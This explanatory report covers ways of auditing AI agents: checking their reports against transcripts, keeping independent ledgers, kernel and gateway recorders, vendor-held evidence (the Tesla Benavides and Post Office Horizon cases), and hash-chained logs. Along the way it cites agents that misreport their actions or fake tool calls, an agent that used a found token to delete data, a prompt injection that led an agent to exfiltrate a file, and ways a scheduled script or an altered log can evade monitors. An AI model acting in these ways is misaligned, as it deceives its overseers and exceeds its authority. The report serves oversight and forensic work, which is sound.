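FaithDetector, a program that Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, compares an AI system's report of its actions with the transcript. In their evaluation, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. However, it can't find actions that the transcript omits.

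A person checking a report can proceed as follows:

1. Save the report, the transcript and any written reasoning before questioning the agent. Note whether the reasoning is the original text or a summary.
2. Split the report into statements that could be wrong separately. "I fixed the bug and deployed the new version" contains at least two. For each, write down the object, version and time it refers to.
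3. Find a record of each statement that the agent did not write and could not alter. In a dispute with the operator, use a record from outside. Don't assume that a transcript is free of the agent's inventions: in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.
4. Give each statement one of Zhao's three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable.
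5. Go through the outside records for actions that the report leaves out, such as the use of an unrelated access token.
6. Question the agent last, in neutral terms, and put any new statements through the same checks.

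## Checking an AI agent's log against an independent record

Comparing an agent's report with its transcript only helps if the transcript is reliable, and someone who wasn't present at the run usually has to assume that it is. Dai and colleagues tested whether such a person could check a harness's log by relying on the harness's own seal, reading the log closely, or comparing it with a second record that the harness did not write.

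### Gaps that nobody planted

The study audited sixteen agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check. The audit included OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Anthropic's Claude Code, whose source code isn't public. A Claude model read each framework's code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A DeepSeek model repeated the audit, also found no such record, and gave the same verdict on fifteen of the frameworks. Human annotators reviewed 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, just short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance. They reviewed none of the verdicts on this property, so the finding depends on two models' reading of the code.

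The researchers also found a fault they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but its log contains neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, every log looked complete and orderly, but 37 of the 412 tool calls were missing, and 19 of the runs had at least one gap.

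SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls, so the missing entries would have described attempts rather than actions. An investigator may still need those entries, as in Nian and colleagues' example of the blocked email.

How often SWE-agent's logs were misleading depended on the model. The researchers' automatic comparison, which missed four of the 19 incomplete logs, found 4 misleading logs in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 in 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 in 28 with GPT-5.5. A firm that switches models could therefore start losing log entries without changing its logging software. The other four harnesses together produced 2 misleading logs in 281.

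### Reading a log closely

The main experiments used five harnesses: three products for everyday programming (aider, cline and opencode) and two research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Each harness attempted fourteen coding tasks twice, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks use small repositories with invented data to recreate faults from real production incidents. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source projects. The experiments included 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

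Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then acted as readers. A reader received the log of one run and two items that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes. It had to describe what the agent did, name the fault and judge whether anyone had altered the log, quoting the passages it relied on.

The readers named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated, meaning that it rested on something other than the agent's own words. They described 87%, 96% and 94% of their quotations as corroborated, while a program that traced each quotation to its author counted only 69%, 41% and 48%. Even the program's standard was lenient, because it accepted tool output that the harness had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from the two items written outside the harness.

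To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers removed, rewrote or added one entry in each of 115 logs. They refined the alterations over five rounds, until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Readers saw only one version at a time. The figures below are for tampering this careful.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
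|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of the altered logs, but it also flagged many sound ones, which an auditor would have to check. If 10 logs out of 100 had been altered, Gemini would, at these rates, flag eight or nine of them and about 38 sound logs, while Claude would flag about five altered logs and five sound ones. The human participants were volunteers whom the researchers knew from their own institution, so trained investigators might do better.

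Omissions were especially hard to notice. In another test, the harness left one of the model's replies out of its log. When asked whether a log was faithful, Claude called 7 of these 14 logs unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did better when the log contained an invented sentence claiming that all the tests had passed. Claude called all 14 of those logs unfaithful, and DeepSeek called 11 of 14 unfaithful. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

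### Keeping a second record

A harness has to call the model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues recorded both activities and called the combined record a *ledger*. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a *proxy*, a program that copies every request and reply. On the computer, a monitor logs every program that starts, every file that changes, and each program's *exit code*, a number the program returns when it finishes that normally indicates success or failure. The ledger is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. Another program copies the harness's own log as it grows, so later edits to that log are visible too.

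To compare the two records, a program first splits the harness's log into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. The program then searches in both directions:

- It looks for each unit of the ledger in the log. If a unit is missing from the log, the harness left it out.
- It looks for each unit of the log in the ledger. If a unit is missing from the ledger, the harness invented or changed it.

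Suppose a tool returned "1 test failed" but the log contains "1 test passed". Searching the log for each result in the ledger should show that the failure is missing, and searching the ledger for each result in the log should show that nothing supports the pass. Two results match only if their text is the same, apart from spacing and how the files encode special characters.

Some units fail to match for innocent reasons. Aider, for example, writes some of its own error messages into the log, where they look like replies from the model. The researchers exempt such units based on the structure of the record. An early draft exempted them based on their wording, but the researchers dropped that rule because a harness built to deceive could copy the wording.

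Each of the two recorders can catch false log entries that the other misses. In one experiment, the researchers made a harness change a failing test's output to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The model traffic then contained the same false result as the log, so comparing the two would not have exposed the change. But the monitor had recorded the test program's exit code. Checking the exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and raised no alarms in 14 runs without falsification.

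Giving the ledger to a reader does not replace the mechanical comparison. When the researchers gave models the ledger for the first 140 runs without that comparison, the rate at which each model named the fault changed by about two points or less. The models mostly quoted the agent's own words from the ledger, which proves only that the agent wrote them, not that they are true.

### How well the comparison worked

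In the easiest test, the researchers modified aider to falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half of them and adding a claim that tests had passed in the other half. Comparing the log with the independent record exposed the falsification in all 28 runs. Aider's log also had a hash chain, but it verified in every run and so did not detect any of the changes.

An auditor normally has to check a log without the original, using rules written before the log arrived. Dai and colleagues simulated this with 115 altered logs from the DeepSeek runs. Comparing these logs with an independent record revealed 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, 38 of 43 additions and all 28 rewrites.

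In that test, the search from log to ledger falsely flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, and one when it also used exemptions they added after reading some of the logs. Most of the 37 were flagged because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the model traffic doesn't contain it.

The researchers then fixed every rule and exemption before making the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. This time the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the search from log to ledger flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The search from ledger to log flagged 15 of them, all SWE-agent logs with real gaps.

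Finding no false flags in 84 logs is compatible with a false-flag rate of up to about 3.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rate is *p* and the logs are independent, the chance of seeing no false flag is (1 − *p*)^84, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.5%. At that rate, a firm that checked 10,000 sound logs a month would have to look into about 350 false flags.

The logs weren't fully independent either, because they came from repeated attempts at fourteen tasks on three harnesses. False flags can cluster by harness, as in the earlier test, where 27 of the 37 came from SWE-agent. Finding zero false flags is good evidence for log formats whose quirks the researchers already knew, but a harness with an unfamiliar format might produce many at first.

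Rules that accept almost anything would also produce no false flags, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different task. The program flagged every one. They later applied the fixed rules to cline and opencode with GPT-5.5 and found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false flags in 56 unaltered logs. Five of the 52 count as found only under a scoring method chosen after the original script failed to read opencode's database export properly. An adversarial test of the comparison exposed one gap, which the researchers have since repaired.

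The operator runs the computer that keeps the ledger, so the ledger is independent of the harness but not of the operator, and better matching can't fix that. The model provider's copies matched the ledger for all 708 calls of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and using them in the comparison led to the same findings. So if the operator had rewritten the model traffic in the ledger, the provider's copies would have revealed it. But the provider returned copies of only 72% of cline's calls and 74% of opencode's in the later runs, and it has no copy of the exit codes.

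The proxy added a median of only about 1.2 milliseconds per model call. The ledger needs to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, but the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because it saved a new copy of a log file whenever a harness rewrote it.

The study covers short coding tasks under one operator, and even there the comparison doesn't check everything. It leaves out the prompts that the harness writes, so a log that misstated the user's instructions could pass. The ledger contains only an exit code for the last tool output of a run, so it can show that a test failed but not what the test printed.

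### Reconciling two records

Comparing two records of the same events in both directions is called *reconciliation*, and it works outside coding too. In Zhao's example of the signed log with three emails, an auditor found the fourth by reconciling the log with the mail gateway's. An auditor can proceed like this:

1. Decide which period and which channels the comparison covers, and what counts as one event in each record. An email to three people may be one entry in the agent's log and three in the gateway's.
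2. List the innocent mismatches, such as retries and clock differences, before looking at the records. If more turn up later, report the results with and without them, as Dai and colleagues did with their 37 false flags and one.
3. Match entries by a shared identifier if there is one. Otherwise use the content, the recipient and the time.
4. Search in both directions and follow up every entry that has no partner. An entry that appears only in the agent's log may be an invention, or the action may have taken a route that the other recorder doesn't cover.
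5. Treat any channel without a second record as unknown. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the absence of an entry from a gateway's log means something only where all traffic has to pass through the gateway.
6. Test the method by deleting some known entries from a copy of the log, and by comparing the log with the wrong month's records. The method should find the deletions and report a flood of mismatches.

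A second record can reveal missing log entries that a list of expected actions would not. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) tested both methods by having two AI models work on small accounting problems, then deleting every tool call from the logs of 48 runs. A second record, written as each tool finished, revealed the loss in all 48 runs. A list of required tools revealed it in only 24, because the calls in the other runs were optional. However, the log and the second record came from the same running program, so a fault in that program could have damaged both.

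*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a reconciler for an agent that investigates faults in Oracle's cloud systems. Separate recorders log the agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes in a folder that the agent can read but not change. The reconciler checks for logged actions missing from the agent's own account and for reported actions missing from the logs. It also compares the details of each call, so it can catch errors that a comparison of tool names alone would miss. In one such error that Vispute and Kadam observed, the agent reported searching the Montreal region after sending a request for Ashburn. The reconciler also gives each investigation a score between 0 and 1, but an investigation could score high even if the one action that matters was hidden, so an auditor should read the list of mismatches.

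### Where to put the second recorder

The model traffic and the agent's own computer are not the only places to write a second record. The table compares four options.

| Place | What the record covers | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls | The arguments and results of calls sent through it | Actions by any other route | Connecting every tool to the gateway |
| Operating system | Programs, files and connections on one computer | The purpose of an action, and what happens on other computers | Tasks took 0.2% to 8% longer in most tests |
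| Network boundary | Addresses, times and amounts of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic, and local actions | Blocking other routes can break software |
| The other party to a transaction | What that party received and returned | Everything the agent did elsewhere | Persuading the other party to take part |

A gateway's log is the easiest to read because it already describes actions as tools and arguments. Its main weakness is that agents can bypass the gateway. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for a gateway on a separate machine, a compromised agent that still has its own built-in tools can act without contacting the gateway.

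Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes recording requests at the point where an agent proves its identity to a service. A separate program holds the keys, signs each request that the rules allow, and logs the requests it signs and those it refuses. For actions that require no key, such as editing a local file, the record relies on the harness's own account and labels it as such. Nobody has built the full system yet, and it would miss calls that use other credentials. In the PocketOS case, the agent found an access token in a file, so this kind of recorder would have logged nothing about the deletion unless the hosting company had stopped accepting such tokens.

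Recorders in the operating system are harder for an agent to avoid. The system's core, called the *kernel*, handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or use the network. A Linux feature called eBPF lets people run small monitoring programs inside the kernel without changing the agent. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to log these requests and to read the agent's traffic with the model before encryption and after decryption. The tool links a model's reply to later events by checking which program started which, whether the events came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether the same file names or commands appear in both. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server, and the tool recorded the whole sequence. Running the tool slowed three coding workloads by 0.4% to 4.9%.

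This kind of linking fails when an agent arranges for something to happen later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a harmful script, schedules it to run in an hour and exits. The system's scheduler starts the script, so the script doesn't descend from the agent, and by then the time window has closed. Bao and colleagues label each exchange with the model, and the label passes to the files that the agent writes and then to any program that opens them. In two case studies, they traced delayed actions back to the exchange that had caused them, and the method increased running time by up to 8%. They haven't measured how often the labels spread too far or get lost, so an investigator should treat a label as a lead to confirm.

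Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track programs and files in a similar way, which lengthens tasks by 0.2% to 3.5%. They don't try to recover what anyone asked the agent to do, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the kernel. An operator with full control of the computer could tamper with it, so these recorders are better evidence against an agent than against its operator.

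Kernel records are very complete but rather hard to interpret. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that they show everything that happens within one step of a run, while the agent's own record shows only the tool call. By the count in *guardscope* (2026), a kernel recorder covers 13 of the 15 routes by which an agent can act, but it doesn't identify the tool or the session, and it also picks up unrelated programs. For Zhao's email of 4 March, such a record might show that a program connected to the mail server at 10:02, but not whether a person had approved the message.

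A network record gives little detail about what an agent did because most traffic is encrypted. Restricting network access is more useful for making other recorders hard to avoid. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues blocked every route out of the agent's environment except the proxy, and no other connection succeeded in 84 runs. In an earlier test, however, the block also stopped aider from downloading a file of model settings. Aider then used a much lower limit on reply length, seven runs ended after a single call, and the researchers had to repeat the test.

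The operator normally controls all of these recorders, so in a dispute with the operator, the other party to the transaction is a better source. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that a service sign a receipt for each call it receives from an agent, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The operator couldn't forge the receipt or remove it. The receipt would contain only hashes of the request and the reply, so the owner would need the original text from somewhere else to find out what the agent had asked for.

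Figuera acknowledges that an agent that never calls a service leaves no receipt, that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The lack of incentive is probably the biggest obstacle, because an operator can install a gateway on its own but can't make its customers' banks and mail providers sign receipts.

### Earlier systems for mutual checking

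Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) deals with networks of computers whose owners don't trust each other. Each computer logs the messages it sends and receives. The sender attaches to each message a signed commitment to its log entry, and the receiver returns a commitment to the matching entry with its acknowledgement. If either computer later drops or changes its entry, the other can prove it.

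Other computers in the network act as witnesses. They collect the commitments, which prevents a computer from showing different logs to different partners. They also *replay* each log by feeding the logged inputs into a correct copy of the software and checking that it produces the logged outputs.

Haeberlen and colleagues proved that their system eventually exposes, or leaves under permanent suspicion, at least one culprit for every fault that affects an honest computer, provided that each computer or one of its witnesses is honest. But it can't expose a message that two dishonest computers exchange and both conceal, if the message doesn't affect any other computer. It also can't detect that a weather station has reported a light breeze as a gale, because the log contains only the false reading. Both limits also apply to AI agents, since a service can help an operator hide a call, and two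 records can contain the same false input.

To catch every fault, the computers must also exchange a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits the system to networks of hundreds. If the owners accept a small chance of missing a fault, the number of messages grows only logarithmically, and much larger networks become practical.

*A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) applied the argument to companies that rent computers from a cloud provider. If data leaks or a result is wrong, the customer and the provider may be unable to tell which of them caused it, and without solid evidence neither can hold the other responsible. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) moved the recorder underneath the software by running programs in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that can also record evidence of what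 a program did, in a form that its owner can't later disown. One of the paper's examples is the online game Counterstrike, in which each player's computer keeps its own count of ammunition, so the other players can't easily tell whether somebody is cheating. The method works on unmodified programs, so it can be used when an auditor can't change the software.

Replay is hard to apply to AI agents. *PeerReview* works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but an agent may respond differently to the same request. An auditor who reran an agent and got a different result would learn little about the original run. Dai and colleagues, who cite both systems, compare separately written records but don't replay anything. The harness is ordinary software, though, so an auditor could perhaps replay the harness alone, using the model's replies from the ledger. This would test whether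 the harness had followed its published code, which comparing records can't establish.

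## Weighing records that the vendor controls

A vendor's log is an outside check on the operator, but when the vendor's own product or conduct is in question, the log is an interested party's own record. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's copies, and the two matched byte for byte. The provider was an outsider with nothing at stake in that comparison. In a dispute about whether the model gave dangerous advice, the provider would be defending its own product, and the same copies would be much weaker evidence.

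A provider's interest in its log can change during an investigation. Suppose a firm uses the provider's copy to find out what instructions its harness sent to the model, and then decides to blame the model. From then on, the provider has a stake in what the copy contains and who sees it.

A vendor can shape the evidence without altering any entries, and hash chains and signatures don't prevent this. The vendor decides what to record and how long to keep it. It may own the only software that can read the format, and it usually searches the records itself when somebody asks for data.

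### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

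The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the car's computer normally packs the data from such a crash into one file, called a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla. Tesla can then use the file to make a video of what the car detected and what it was planning to do. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon, who were suing Tesla, began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023.

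Tesla said it had searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted it had held the data since before the lawsuit began.

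*Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post story by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that a self-described hacker known as greentheonly made the discovery using a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's storage. As Teslas normally do, the car had marked its own copy of the snapshot for deletion once Tesla's server confirmed receipt, but the storage still held both the marked data and the confirmation. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer hired by the plaintiffs, testified about the data at the trial.

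The car also held details of Tesla's copy of the snapshot. Moore found the file name, checksum (a fingerprint of the contents) and exact path on the server, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). The plaintiffs could therefore ask for that file instead of relying on Tesla to search again.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but that there was not enough evidence it had acted intentionally. She refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment, but ordered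 it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

At the trial, jurors watched a video that greentheonly had made from the snapshot. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path through where the couple stood. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in a little under two seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both sides had the same data on what the car had detected, but they still disagreed about who was to blame.

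In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

It isn't clear how much the missing data contributed to the jury's verdict against Tesla. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about the data. The judge had ruled the missing data irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla's conduct showed it knew the car was defective. Tesla also quoted the plaintiffs' main expert as telling the press that the jury was punishing a cover-up. But two specialists in vehicle data interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) emphasised other factors, including weak driver monitoring and Tesla's marketing.

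Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups and three state attorneys general filed briefs supporting Tesla, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) and Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The plaintiffs got the snapshot because a second copy had survived in police storage for five years. Greentheonly told the Washington Post that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that the same method wouldn't work on a similar crash today.

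### What the vendor records

Engineers usually decide what to log months or years before any dispute. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a set of teaching exercises on AI evidence, lists some of the choices. A system may log each tool call with its arguments and result, or only that a call took place. It may store a prompt or just its hash. It may log every request or one in a hundred. A one-in-a-hundred sample is often enough to monitor performance, but it cannot support a claim about every email an agent sent in March.

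Some omissions are easy to overlook. A log may show who approved an action and when, but not how long that person had the request on screen, so an auditor can't tell whether they had time to read it. If a log names the service but not the model version, and the vendor has updated the model since the incident, the auditor can't tell from the log which version was running.

In one of the exercises, a student argues that an agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence. The tutor accepts that people design logs but denies that they do so with a defence in mind, since engineers mostly care about debugging, cost and speed. This seems right, so an investigator doesn't need to prove a bad motive to ask for the log's design as well as the log itself, including the list of fields, the sampling rate and the settings in force on the day of the incident.

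### How long the vendor keeps it

Model providers delete most business traffic quickly. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a company blog post, gives 30 days as the default retention period for OpenAI's API (the interface that other companies' software uses). In 2025, Google's Gemini API documentation gave 55 days for prompts and replies stored to detect abuse. These periods change, and individual contracts can differ, so an operator should check its own terms.

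Some customers arrange *zero data retention*, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and replies after processing them. A law firm or hospital may have good reasons to want this, but it also gives up the provider's copy, which may be the only record of the model traffic that its own staff can't edit.

Legal disputes take much longer than 30 days. In *Benavides*, two years passed between the crash and the first lawsuit, and another two before the plaintiffs asked for the crash data. US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records after it should have expected a lawsuit, but a model provider that nobody has contacted may have no reason to expect one.

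A court can also order a company to stop deleting records. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the system reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case.

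OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the judge approved in October. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and to go on preserving data from accounts the newspapers identified. OpenAI never stored traffic under zero-retention terms, so even the earlier, broader order could not recover it.

### Who can read it

The police had the Autopilot computer in the *Benavides* case within two months of the crash, but they couldn't read it. The lead investigator, Corporal David Riso, took it to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

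Switching on the computer could itself have destroyed evidence. Moore said that doing so starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, that put the snapshot at risk. For the same reason, Greentheonly opposed Tesla's later proposal to power up the computer. It is safer to copy the storage first, with someone independent present, and then let the vendor's engineers work on the copy.

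Data that anyone can open may still need the vendor's explanation. Tesla argued that the car had detected the parked SUV only in "shadow mode", in which software collects data for developing future features and cannot brake or steer. Someone who saw only the label on the video would probably assume that the car could have acted on the detection. To test Tesla's explanation, an outsider would need the software's documentation or code as well as the snapshot.

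AI agents' logs raise the same difficulty. ComplexDiscovery gives the example of a field named "guardrail_triggered". A reader may take this as proof that a safeguard worked, when the entry might mean only that a filter matched a word. Log formats also change, so Darinor recommends recording the versions of the log format, harness and model in every entry.

### Who decides what to hand over

People who ask a vendor for records usually have to describe them without having seen them. Riso testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what to put in his letter instead. According to Electrek, he received call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but not the data from the Autopilot computer. Electrek treats this as deliberate deception, which goes further than the judge's finding. But even if the lawyer meant well, Tesla had worded the request for evidence that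 it held.

The wording mattered again in court, where Tesla argued that it had not disobeyed any instruction to produce the snapshot because a hearing in March 2024 had concerned log data and the video. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that nobody could make the video without the snapshot. Someone requesting an AI agent's records can avoid this kind of argument by asking for the underlying data as well as any report or video made from it. They can also ask the vendor to list the places it searched and the identifiers it used. In *Benavides*, that list would have shown that Tesla's conclusion depended on two indexes being complete.

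In a separate case in a Florida state court, the plaintiffs wanted records of Tesla's vehicle testing, which the court had ordered Tesla to produce in 2023. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla delivered about 5,200 pages in March 2025 without the reports the plaintiffs had asked for, then 123,000 pages on 25 July, four days before a hearing on sanctions. In October the judge found that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard for the orders. According to the order, as quoted in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025), the format made the documents "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". Some coverage attributes this order to *Benavides*, where the judge found only negligence.

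Relatives of a dead user can face a harder problem, because they may not know what the conversations contained. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them at length when they sued OpenAI that August. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI in December 2025. Her son had posted some of his ChatGPT conversations online, but the estate alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the full history.

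A provider has reasons to be careful about releasing a dead user's conversations to relatives. The user may have told the chatbot things they would never have wanted their family to read, and the conversations may describe other people who are still alive. But when the relatives are suing the provider, withholding the conversations also protects the provider. A judge could read them privately and decide which parts to release, so that neither side had the final say.

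An operator that depends on a vendor's logs can use its contract to specify which records it may demand, in what format and how quickly. Without such a term, the other side in a lawsuit may expect the operator to produce logs that only the vendor holds.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-documented harm from treating a supplier's computer records as correct happened in Britain. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the person who ran the branch responsible and often prosecuted them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Some went to prison, and many lost their businesses or homes.

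In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could make a branch's accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely without the branch knowing. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which would have been useful to anyone disputing a shortfall, but the Post Office resisted disclosing it during the litigation. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

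English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that the computer was working before they could rely on its records. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the machine, but it makes the records much harder for a defendant to challenge, because the supplier or the prosecutor usually holds the evidence of faults. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases.

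### Keeping less without losing the evidence

Requiring vendors to keep records longer would preserve more evidence for disputes, but almost all of the extra data would belong to people who never have one. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, and litigants in unrelated cases could ask for it. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a conversation, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in the text.

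European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The possibility of a future lawsuit is a weak purpose, because it would justify keeping everything indefinitely. But a vendor that deletes its logs early also has fewer records to produce in court. An outsider often cannot tell whether a short retention period protects the users or the company, and it may well do both.

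One compromise is for the customer to keep a copy. Darinor suggests that the harness save everything it sends to the model, just before each call. If storage is limited, it should give priority to retrieved documents and stored memories, which differ between runs and are hard to reconstruct. The customer no longer depends on the provider's deletion schedule. But in a dispute with the provider, this copy also comes from one of the parties, and the provider can say that somebody edited it.

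Kuehlewind and Birkholz's idea of registering only a hash can help with that. The provider could delete the text after 30 days but keep a timestamped hash of each request and reply. If the provider also gave the customer the hash at the time of the call, neither could change it later, and both would be protected from a rewritten copy. As with Figuera's receipts, the hash would be useless if the customer had lost the text.

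A hash can also reveal a short or predictable message, because somebody who holds the hash can try likely messages until one matches. The usual protection is to add a long random value to the text before hashing it and store that value with the customer's copy.

A third approach is to delete on the normal schedule but freeze the relevant records when something goes wrong. Insurance Journal reports a lawyer's advice to preserve a crashed car until somebody has established the cause. Similarly, after a report of serious harm, an AI vendor could freeze the affected account's records from the few days around the incident, then lift the freeze if no investigation followed. This would affect far fewer people than the 2025 preservation order did.

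The hold has to begin before the data is gone, so it works best for events that people notice at once, such as a crash or a deleted database. An agent might leak documents for months before anyone finds out, and by then a 30-day log would no longer cover the first leak. The vendor also shouldn't be the only one who can trigger a hold, since it may have something to lose. A customer, a regulator or an injured person needs a way to request one, and a dated receipt to prove they did.

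## Making records tamper-evident and proving what produced them

If a provider gives its customer a hash of each call when the call is made, neither can rewrite that call later without the other finding out. Exchanging hashes one at a time is clumsy for a log with a million entries, and it allows other tricks, such as deleting the newest entries or showing two people different logs. Cryptographers have worked on these problems since around 1990, and their methods can now expose almost any change made to an entry after it is logged. An entry that was false from the start is harder to deal with, and the techniques for it are newer and less settled.

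### From a locked file to a timestamped chain

The simplest protection is *append-only storage*, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes hardware, such as a write-once disk or a printer. An outsider normally receives only a copy of the log, and can't tell from it whether the operator edited the copy before sending it or temporarily switched off the protection.

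A *hash chain* makes some changes visible in the copy itself. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and H is the hash function, the log stores this fingerprint with the entry:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. If somebody changes entry 500, *h*₅₀₀ no longer matches it. Recomputing *h*₅₀₀ then makes *h*₅₀₁ wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Removing or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain.

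However, the formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can change entry 500 and recompute every later fingerprint in seconds on an ordinary computer. The chain also doesn't protect its last entry, because no later fingerprint depends on it.

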